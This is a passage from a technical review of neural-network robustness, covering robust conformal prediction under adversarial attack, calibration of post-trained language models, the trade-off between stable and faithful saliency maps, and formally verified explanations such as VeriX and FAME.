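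Running a network 150 times for each camera frame may still be too slow for an aircraft. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces this to one run on a noisy copy of the frame by certifying the conformal procedure as a whole. The guarantee averages over the noise as well as the images. It also requires the noise to be random at the time of use, since an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed.

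These methods all protect new inputs but assume the held-out examples are trustworthy. Zargarbashi and colleagues also considered an attacker who alters the held-out data to distort the threshold. With 100 to 150 held-out CIFAR-10 images, changing just two labels reduced coverage from 89.7 to 85.9 per cent. A threshold that allows for the two changes restored coverage to 90.1 per cent, but the average set grew from 1.41 to 1.62 labels. Protecting against changes to the images themselves can enlarge the sets much more. When the attacker could alter every held-out image by a length of 0.25, the average set had 7.3 of the 10 labels.

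### Whether the worst case is the right target

An operator may accept some loss of coverage under attack in exchange for smaller prediction sets, if the loss has a known limit. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) shows how to calculate that limit for ordinary conformal sets. It uses networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and the result holds for perturbations of every size at once. A specification could then require, for example, 95 per cent coverage on ordinary images and at least 85 per cent under attack. Sets small enough to be useful may meet that requirement even when they cannot achieve 95 per cent in both conditions.

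In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues proposed weakening the requirement by guaranteeing coverage for most perturbations of an input instead of all of them, which permits smaller sets. This suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker would look for the exceptions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes less demanding certificates whose guarantees hold on average over inputs. It notes that one general approach, robust conformal risk control, needs the worst-case loss for every held-out example, "which is itself a certification problem". The difficulty of verifying large networks therefore carries over to their uncertainty estimates.

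In some applications, the attacker's options are limited enough to avoid the trade-off. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies software that detects break-ins from network traffic, where an intruder controls only some of the measured features. If the score depends only on quantities that the intruder's changes do not affect, the attack cannot affect the coverage, and the guarantee is exact. The prediction sets may still be larger, because the score leaves out information that would help on ordinary traffic. This approach is less promising for camera images, where an attacker might be able to alter any pixel.

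### Adversarial training and the size of sets

Robust conformal methods take the network as given, so a more robust network should give smaller sets. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that this is generally true but has exceptions. When they attacked ordinary networks with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, the average set grew from 1.03 labels to nearly all 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 2.39 to nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. Coverage stayed high, unlike in Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's tests, probably because Liu and colleagues had set the threshold on attacked images. Such a threshold carries no guarantee against a different or stronger attack.

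Adversarial training reduced the average set size under attack to 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.29 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues then tried two refinements, TRADES and MART, which mainly aim to raise accuracy under attack. The table gives that accuracy in per cent and the average number of labels per set. Caltech-256 contains photographs of everyday objects, and CUB-200 contains photographs of birds.

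| Images | Standard: accuracy | Standard: set size | TRADES: accuracy | TRADES: set size | MART: accuracy | MART: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.8 | 2.5 | 50.5 | 2.5 | 48.7 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 12.2 | 27.4 | 15.3 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.4 | 23.7 | 43.7 | 22.8 | 44.6 | 28.9 |
| CUB-200 | 23.3 | 17.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 |

MART raised accuracy under attack and enlarged the prediction sets on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues say that both MART and TRADES often enlarge the sets, but TRADES did so only on the bird dataset, where its accuracy was also lower. Accuracy can rise while the sets grow because accuracy counts only the top label. Set size also depends on how far down the ranking the true label falls when the network is wrong, and on how widely the network spreads its probability over the other labels.

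Changes to adversarial training can avoid the larger sets. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for spreading the probability widely and gave more weight to training images on which the true label ranked in a promising position. This produced smaller sets with three adversarial training methods on the same four collections. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also finds that, under certain conditions, adversarial training gives smaller sets on average than ordinary training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that adversarial training gives larger sets on unaltered images, because it makes networks less certain in general. An assessor should therefore ask for set sizes with and without an attack.

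### Language models after post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developers then post-train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks. Post-training can also worsen calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave a calibration error of 0.007 on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. The comparison does not separate the effects of safety training and helpfulness training.

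Some of the loss is easy to reverse. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that post-training with human feedback made a model's probabilities too extreme, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them. The model still had information about which answers were doubtful, but its probabilities exaggerated the differences. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the confidence post-trained models state in words or numbers is often better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

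More recent work has looked at models that learn from automatic checks of their answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani and colleagues found in 2025 that such training harmed calibration. They had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from its reward. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward becomes

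p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In the experiments, calibration improved and accuracy did not suffer. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the damage to calibration, and that post-training can be useful without harming calibration.

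*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined the confidence that GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama-3 70B state in their answers. In most of the tests on GPT-4, calibration error was higher on questions altered by an attack than on the originals. Both models are several generations old by late 2026, and post-training methods differ between developers and change with each release. Calibration figures for one model are therefore weak evidence about its successor, and a developer who relies on stated confidence should measure calibration again after every round of post-training.

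## Robust predictions, stable explanations and faithful explanations

A robustness certificate for a network's label does not cover the network's confidence or its explanations. An applicant who submits a saliency map with such a certificate may be making three separate claims: that the prediction is robust, that the map hardly changes under small disturbances (stability), and that the map matches what the model computes (faithfulness). Establishing two of these claims does not guarantee the third.

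Suppose a positive score means "runway", a negative score means "no runway", and the explanation is the slope of the score. If f(x) = 5 + 0.01 sin(1000x), the score stays between 4.99 and 5.01, so the label never changes. But the slope is 10 cos(1000x), which swings from 10 to −10 when x moves by about 0.003. The prediction is robust, and the explanation is faithful but unstable. If f(x) = x, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the explanation is faithful and stable, but the prediction is not robust at x = 0.001, where a change of −0.002 reverses the label. Now let f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + x₁, and replace the slope with an explanation that always gives all the credit to x₂. Near the origin the prediction is robust and the explanation is stable, but the explanation is unfaithful because x₂ has no influence on the score.

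### Averaging over a kink

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, the slope of the winning label's score with respect to each pixel. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), raw gradients in practice have no fixed limit on how fast they change with the input. This is a main reason for methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

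The function f(x) = |x| shows what averaging gains and loses. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so two inputs 0.0002 apart can have explanations that differ by 2. Averaging the slope over a window from x − w to x + w gives

E(x) = x/w, for x between −w and w.

With w = 0.1 and x = 0.05, the window runs from −0.05 to 0.15. The slope is −1 on a quarter of it and 1 on the rest, so the average is 0.5, although the true slope at x is 1. The averaged explanation is stable because its rate of change never exceeds 1/w, which is 10 here. Its squared error, integrated over all x, is 2w/3. Doubling w therefore halves the largest rate of change and doubles the error.

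Whether 0.5 is the wrong answer depends on the size of the changes that the explanation is meant to predict. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an explanation as the average of

(I · E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where I is a random change to the input. Suppose I is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. From x = 0.05, a step of 0.1 to the left leaves |x| at 0.05, and a step to the right raises it by 0.1. The true slope of 1 predicts the step to the right perfectly but is wrong by 0.1 about the step to the left, so its infidelity is 0.005. The averaged slope of 0.5 is wrong by 0.05 in both directions, and its infidelity is 0.0025. No other single number does better. For very small changes the order reverses, and Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the least infidelity then approaches the exact gradient.

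Yeh and colleagues also found that moderate smoothing improved both stability and fidelity in most of their experiments. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a similar result for a method that stabilises maps by sampling. The method slightly lowered some explanations' scores on traditional tests of faithfulness but raised their scores on the paper's proposed robust versions of those tests. A claim that smoothing harms or helps faithfulness therefore needs to specify the size and kind of change used in the test.

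### When no explanation can be both faithful and stable

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove a general limit. They call an explanation E locally faithful to a model f at x if, for some constant c > 0 and every x′ near x,

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The explanation must therefore change at least in proportion to the output. If arbitrarily small changes to the input can make the output jump by 0.5, the explanation must jump by at least 0.5c, so no locally faithful explanation can be stable at that point.

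The theorem covers decision trees and any other system whose output switches abruptly. Neural network scores are usually continuous, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the inequality still limits how stable a locally faithful explanation can be. If a score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of 0.01, such an explanation must change at an average rate of at least 80c over that distance.

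This definition of faithfulness is open to objection. It classes a linear model's gradient as unfaithful because the gradient is the same everywhere while the output varies, even though the gradient describes the model completely. The definition better suits explanations that divide the output among the features, for instance by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. It also does not explain the problem with |x|, whose output never jumps. Sengupta and colleagues stress that reliable explanations are still possible in general, and suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the jumps.

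A different conflict arises when people use explanations to decide what to change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, in general, no single method of scoring features can both be stable and point to a change that achieves the user's goal. Suppose a monitor flags food as unsafe between 5 and 60 °C, and a cook can change the temperature by at most 40 degrees. A positive score means "heat it" and a negative score means "cool it". Only heating works at 50 °C, and only cooling works at 10 °C. At every temperature in between, at least one of the two works, so the score should never be zero. But a stable score changes gradually, so it has to pass through zero between negative and positive, and at that point it gives no advice.

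Fokkema and colleagues construct counterexamples for several popular methods, including SmoothGrad. One way to avoid this problem is to let the explanation contain several sets of scores, so that the cook sees both options wherever both work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about ranking correlated features, but it uses "stability" to mean agreement between different models, not between nearby inputs.

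### Choosing a balance

Most explanation methods fix the balance between faithfulness and stability indirectly, through their design. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user set it. For these two properties, their method looks for the explanations that minimise

total of ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² + λ · total of s(x, x′) · ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²,

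where ∇f(x) is the gradient and s(x, x′) is larger for more similar inputs. The first term penalises departures from the gradient, and the second penalises differences between the explanations of similar inputs. Both can be zero only if the gradient never changes, which means that the model is linear.

Two similar inputs can lie on either side of the kink in |x|, where the slopes are −1 and 1. If s = 1 and the pair counts once, the best explanations are −b and b, with b = 1/(1 + 2λ). Setting λ = 0 reproduces the true slopes, λ = 0.5 gives −0.5 and 0.5, and a very large λ gives almost zero for both. Each positive λ gives a point on the Pareto front for these two penalties. By contrast, Tadesse and colleagues found that adjusting SmoothGrad's settings did not predictably trade one property for the other.

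The calculation is harder when new inputs arrive one at a time, because each explanation depends on those of its neighbours, which depend on those of their own neighbours. Tadesse and colleagues show that the problem is then equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a standard way of fitting a smooth function to noisy observations, which here are the gradients.

The right setting depends on the task. In user studies that Tadesse and colleagues cite, people checking a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, while people predicting how it would respond to altered inputs did better with stable ones. If a landing system therefore gives pilots and accident investigators different maps, an assessor has to examine each map separately.

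### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

The methods above change the explanation but not the model. Training can also change the model so that its raw gradient is easier to read. Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to have sparse saliency maps, with most of the weight on a few pixels, and these maps often follow the outlines of objects.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found that robust networks in general have maps that align better with the image, and that the connection is stronger the more linear the network is. A linear score w·x makes the reason visible. Its gradient is w, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is

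|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the map, both treated as lists of numbers. Among images of equal length, those farther from the boundary therefore align more closely with the map.

An account of the sparsity followed in October 2026, from Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. For small ε, the most harmful attack moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its slope, and changes the score by about

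ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|),

where g₁ to g_d are the slopes. Compare a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) with one of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both have Euclidean length 1, but with ε = 0.1 the attacker can change the score by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Training against such attacks therefore favours the sparse gradient. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the attacker can change the score by 0.1 in both cases, and the preference disappears.

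Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow, and ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach classifiers that have the lowest possible error and, among those, minimise the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity. The theorem applies to a method closely related to adversarial training, and the two are the same only for certain loss functions. It does not cover deep networks.

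Their experiments suggest that the mechanism also operates in deep networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradients became sparser as ε grew. Even a small ε had this effect while keeping ordinary accuracy close to that of standard training. One of their measures, the share of slopes below a fixed threshold, would also rise if every slope shrank. But a second measure, which ignores overall size, also rose with ε, though not when they trained against Euclidean attacks.

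### Stability relative to the output

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found that adversarial training can improve one kind of stability and worsen another. To measure input-side stability, they added random noise to an image without changing its label and compared the structure of the saliency maps before and after. Adversarially trained networks were more stable on this measure than ordinary ones on all three datasets.

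Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the network's scores. It is the largest value, over nearby inputs with the same label, of

relative change in the map / change in the scores,

so a lower figure is better. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a remedy, which adds a smoothing block after the network's first block of layers. The block blurs the features computed there with a Gaussian filter, mixes the results and adds them to the original features. The aim is to remove abrupt local fluctuations that would otherwise make the gradient change rapidly.

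The table gives results for plain gradient maps on a set of small clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). Sparsity runs from 0, when all pixels have equal weight, to nearly 1, when a single pixel has all of it. The faithfulness score comes from a test that blanks out pixels and fills the gaps from neighbouring ones, and higher is better. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output-side ratio | Faithfulness |
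|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Clothing | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
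| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training raised the output-side ratio on every dataset. Smoothing undid about two thirds of the rise on clothing and four fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy by four points on ImageNette, where the adversarially trained network was already not very robust. The ratio also depended on the choice of filter. On clothing, a median filter lowered the ratio for plain gradients to 10.01, below that of the ordinary network, but raised it from 9.19 to 11.94 for integrated gradients, which average the slopes along a path from a blank image.

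A network can have a higher ratio even when its map changes less. Suppose that, under the same noise, an ordinary network's map changes by 60 per cent and its scores by 0.3, while a robust network's map changes by 30 per cent and its scores by 0.1. The robust network's map is more stable, but its ratio is 3, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. Adversarial training can raise the ratio in this way because it makes scores less sensitive to the input. Sparsity may also contribute, because the measure divides each pixel's change by its original value, and sparse maps have many values near zero. An assessor cannot distinguish these effects from a real loss of stability using the reported ratios alone, and should also ask for the change in the map and the change in the scores separately.

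Bhusal and colleagues support their approach with a bound for a single unit that computes H(w·x). The gradient is H′(w·x)·w, and it changes by at most

(largest value of |H″|) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Stable gradients therefore need small weights and low curvature, meaning a slope that changes slowly. The bound does not apply to the ReLU units in most image classifiers, because their slope jumps at zero. Even low curvature is not always enough. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the function they explain.

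### Does robustness make networks harder to interpret?

Tambon and colleagues suspect that robust training might harm explainability, on the premises that robust networks need more capacity and that networks with more capacity are harder to interpret. The evidence for the second premise is much weaker than for the first.

For the first premise, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks on which every classifier in a simple class is vulnerable to attack but more complex classifiers are robust. In some of them, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex. This shows that robustness can require more capacity, but not that it always does. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) supports the premise in a synthetic setting where a model learns from examples in its input. Under attack, models needed extra examples to keep their error at a fixed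 level, and that number grew more slowly with attack strength in larger models. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) found that simpler classifiers did better in robust training, but there "simpler" means having fewer output classes, so the result does not contradict the premise.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, provide the most direct evidence on the second premise. They tested whether people could understand individual units in nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

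When the reference images were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Larger models were no easier to interpret. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model tested, but Zimmermann and colleagues considered none of the differences practically relevant. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better than an ordinary one when the references were synthetic images, though photographs helped more with both.

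Capacity thus had little effect on how well people understood single units, but a larger network has more units to examine, and its formal explanations take more computation to prove. Comparing the two ResNet-50 networks leaves the argument partly untested because they are the same size. A better test would compare an ordinary network with a larger robust one of equal accuracy.

Other research suggests that robust training may simplify what a network represents. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere with each other. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but a signal of strength 1 in one feature registers as −0.5 in each of the others. If the network drops one feature, the other two can lie at right angles and no longer interfere.

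*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes this to the network dropping the features that attackers can exploit, but leaves open whether real networks become easier to interpret. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, and that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses adversarial training to test whether having simpler features goes together with needing fewer parts to compute an answer, and concludes that it doesn't always.

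### Whether a convincing map is faithful

Sparse maps appeal to people. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps of clothing and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table gives the average ratings and the percentage of students who found each kind of map the most comprehensible in a direct comparison.

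| Training | Enough information | Trust | Most comprehensible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58 |

The students' trust rose by more than a point between ordinary and adversarial training, while the faithfulness score went from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The students evidently responded to something other than measured faithfulness, probably how clean the maps looked. Their ratings also do not show whether the maps would help anyone notice a wrong classification.

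For integrated gradients, the faithfulness score rose further under adversarial training, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. This is some evidence that sparse maps can also be more faithful. But the scores come from different networks, which may respond differently to missing pixels regardless of the map's quality.

A noisy map can be perfectly faithful. If a linear classifier relies on thousands of faint pixel patterns, its gradient looks like noise but describes the classifier exactly. Adversarial training produces a different classifier that relies on fewer patterns, so its gradient is sparse. Deleting the small values from the old map would produce a similar picture without changing the model. Suppose one pixel has a slope of 0.1 and ninety others have slopes of 0.01 each. A map showing only the first pixel is sparse but leaves out nine tenths of the total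 slope. An assessor given a sparse map should therefore ask whether the sparsity comes from the model or from later editing, and whether the map was computed from the network that will go into service.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about stability. They argue that an interpretation that holds up across inputs and repeated runs should help uncover the model's real reasoning. A constant map is stable without revealing any reasoning, but they also want interpretations to make predictions that could fail. In their example, a neuron in a translation system is active for sentences about male doctors. It might represent "doctor" or "male", and both readings are reproducible as long as every doctor in the data is a man. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men who aren't doctors, can show which reading is correct.

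*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation may still fail to capture the computation behind the output. Tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of test should be justified by what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its case study is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for generating the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender refused them credit. A test that suits these notices may not suit a runway detector, where the investigator wants to know which pixels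 moved the estimated position and by how much.

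## Proofs about explanations

The blanking test of faithfulness depends on what replaces the missing pixels. A formal explanation removes this dependence by covering every replacement within a stated range. It is a set S of input features that satisfies

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S and differs from x by at most r in each other feature.

The features in S are fixed and the others can vary. This is the robustness condition with part of the input fixed, so a verifier that proves robustness can also check an explanation. Numerical outputs may again vary within an agreed tolerance. Other names for a formal explanation are "abductive", "sufficient" and "robust" explanation. The whole input is always a formal explanation, but a useless one, so researchers look for small sets of features.

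### Freeing one feature at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, apply an older procedure to neural networks.

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Pick a feature and ask a verifier whether the prediction can change when this feature and all the free ones move by up to r.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, free the feature. If the verifier finds an input that changes the prediction, keep the feature fixed.
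4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough. The set of free features only grows, so a feature that failed the check once would fail it again.

Suppose a model computes the score 3a + 2b + c − 2.5 and gives a positive label when the score is above zero. For the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 3.5. In the worst case every free feature falls by r, so a set of fixed features is sufficient if

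3.5 − r · (sum of the free features' weights) > 0.

With r = 0.5, the score never falls below 3.5 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5 even when all three features are free, so the explanation is empty. With r = 1.0, freeing all three could lower the score to −2.5, but fixing a keeps it at 0.5 or more. With r = 1.5, fixing a alone allows a score of −1, so the explanation also needs either b or c.

The order of the checks affects the result. With r = 1.0, checking c first, then b, then a gives the explanation {a}. Checking a first frees it, since the score stays at 0.5 or more, but then neither b nor c can also be freed, so the result is {b, c}. This set is minimal, because removing either feature breaks the guarantee, but it is not minimum, because {a} is smaller and also sufficient. The procedure guarantees only a minimal set, and finding a minimum one can require searching exponentially many candidates. VeriX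 therefore first checks the pixels that affect the network's confidence least. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this order left an average of 181 pixels fixed, compared with 294 for a random order.

When the verifier finds that a feature must stay fixed, it also produces an adversarial example that changes only that feature and free ones. The explanation therefore comes with one adversarial example for each fixed feature. Every adversarial example within the range also changes at least one feature in every formal explanation, since otherwise the explanation's guarantee would be false. For example, with r = 1.0, the input (0, 0, 1) is an adversarial example with a score of −1.5. It changes a, which is in the explanation {a}, and b, which is in the explanation {b, c}.

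### Proven robustness leaves the explanation empty

If a verifier proves that a prediction is robust for a given range, every feature can vary within that range, so the only minimal explanation is the empty set. The converse also holds, since the empty set is sufficient only when the prediction is robust. Wu and colleagues treat this as a case with no valid explanation that requires a larger range. In their example, a network recognises a handwritten 0, and no pixel has to stay fixed at a range of 1 per cent.

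No model can therefore meet a specification that demands both a robustness certificate and an informative formal explanation for the same input and range. Better training makes this conflict more common. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the best certified digit classifier has an empty explanation for at least 94 per cent of test images at a range of 0.3.

An applicant can avoid the conflict by using a larger range for the explanation than for the certificate. The certificate then covers the disturbances expected in service, and the explanation identifies features that would matter if the input changed more. In the linear example, the explanation stops being empty at r = 3.5/6 (about 0.58), which is also the distance to the nearest adversarial example under the maximum norm. At r = 3.5, all three features must stay fixed because c alone can then reduce the score to zero. The minimum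 explanation never shrinks as the range grows, because a set sufficient for one range is sufficient for every smaller one.

Proof is harder at larger ranges, where more of the network's units are unstable and relaxations are looser. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) computed explanations for networks that had certified training, but at ranges larger than those used in training. The digit classifiers were trained to withstand changes of 0.2, and their explanations used a range of 0.25. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained for changes of 2 steps per pixel, and their explanations used ranges of 8 and 16 steps. Certified training therefore made these networks easy to verify mainly at smaller ranges, where many explanations would be empty.

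Very large ranges don't solve the problem either, because they leave few pixels free and extend the guarantee to images that would never occur. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel according to the range at which it has to be fixed, so users can choose a range that suits their application. This also lets an applicant choose the range that gives the most presentable picture, so an assessor should want the range set in advance.

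### Small sets or quick answers

The basic procedure calls the verifier for every feature, and each call may take exponential time. At a range of 3 per cent, VeriX took an average of 161 seconds to explain a digit for a network with 20 hidden units, and 83 minutes for a small convolutional network. For a similar convolutional network that recognised traffic signs, it took 3.6 hours per image.

An incomplete verifier, which relies on a relaxation, is usually faster but leaves some checks undecided. When a check is undecided, the procedure has to keep the feature fixed, so the resulting set is still sufficient but may contain pixels that a complete verifier would have freed. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on small networks.

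| Images | Range | Complete: pixels fixed | Complete: seconds | Incomplete: pixels fixed | Incomplete: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5% | 181 | 175 | 331 | 106 |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 | 854 | 385 | 858 |

On digits, the incomplete verifier cut the time by 40 per cent but nearly doubled the size of the explanation. On signs, it made little difference to either. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range used for signs, at which the relaxation was usually precise enough to give a definite answer. If they are right, incomplete verifiers lose the most precision at the larger ranges that informative explanations need. But they also make it possible to explain larger networks. VeriX used one to explain a sign classifier with about 106,000 ReLU units, taking 2.4 hours per image.

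### Faster methods

Checking many pixels at once can save time. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which tries to free half of the pixels together and splits the group again if that fails. It also uses the verifier's bounds to choose the order in which it checks pixels. On a convolutional sign classifier, these changes cut the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels.

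Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network instead. They merge units that behave alike and let the smaller network output intervals wide enough to contain the original outputs. Any set that is sufficient for the small network is then sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the pixel must stay fixed. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, and the method splits some units apart and tries again. The final explanation is the same as the basic procedure would give, but the average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds on digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the method's explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the basic procedure.

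*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed feature order. Two features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together. In the linear example with r = 1.0, the score is 3.5. Freeing a can lower it by up to 3 points and freeing b by up to 2, so either can be freed, but not both. FAME uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on how much freeing each pixel can lower the score, then frees the pixels with the smallest bounds as long as the total stays within the margin. In the linear example, this frees c and b, which together lower the score by at most 3, and leaves the minimum explanation {a}.

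For a neural network, the estimated costs are too high because the relaxation has to allow for all pixels changing at once. FAME therefore also computes tighter bounds by assuming that only a limited number of pixels change, and it frees no more than that number at a time. It repeats this with the remaining pixels, then checks any that are left one by one. The table compares FAME with VeriX+ at a range of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs.

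| Network | VeriX+: pixels fixed | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels fixed | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME found smaller sets on three of the four networks, even though VeriX+ used a complete verifier. VeriX+ guarantees only a minimal set, which need not be the smallest, and a good choice of pixels to free can matter more than a precise verifier. Precision still helps, since running VeriX+ on FAME's result for the convolutional digit classifier reduced the set from 122 to 114 pixels, although the total time rose to 34 seconds.

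Boumazouza and colleagues call these four test networks "medium- to large-scale", but each has only 20 ReLU units. They also tried a deeper network with two residual blocks on CIFAR-10, where the complete method ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image. For the full method, which adds the individual checks, they report an average of only 241 free pixels. Extra checks can't reduce the number of free pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images, but both leave more than half of the image fixed.

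De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban worked with the largest networks. Their algorithm, FaVeX, reuses work from one check to the next. When looking for a counterexample, for instance, it starts from the most promising image in the previous search and varies only the new pixel. On fully connected networks with 20 to 100 ReLU units, it was 3 to 16 times faster than checking pixels in batches as VeriX+ does, and produced almost identical explanations.

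The standard definition became an obstacle on larger networks because the verifier found no counterexamples within 60 seconds per check, which left every fixed pixel undecided. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore divide the pixels into free pixels, pixels with a counterexample, and undecided pixels. Later checks also let the undecided pixels vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives averages over ten images for the three-layer networks (about 25,000 ReLU units) and over only three images for the seven-layer networks (about 230,000).

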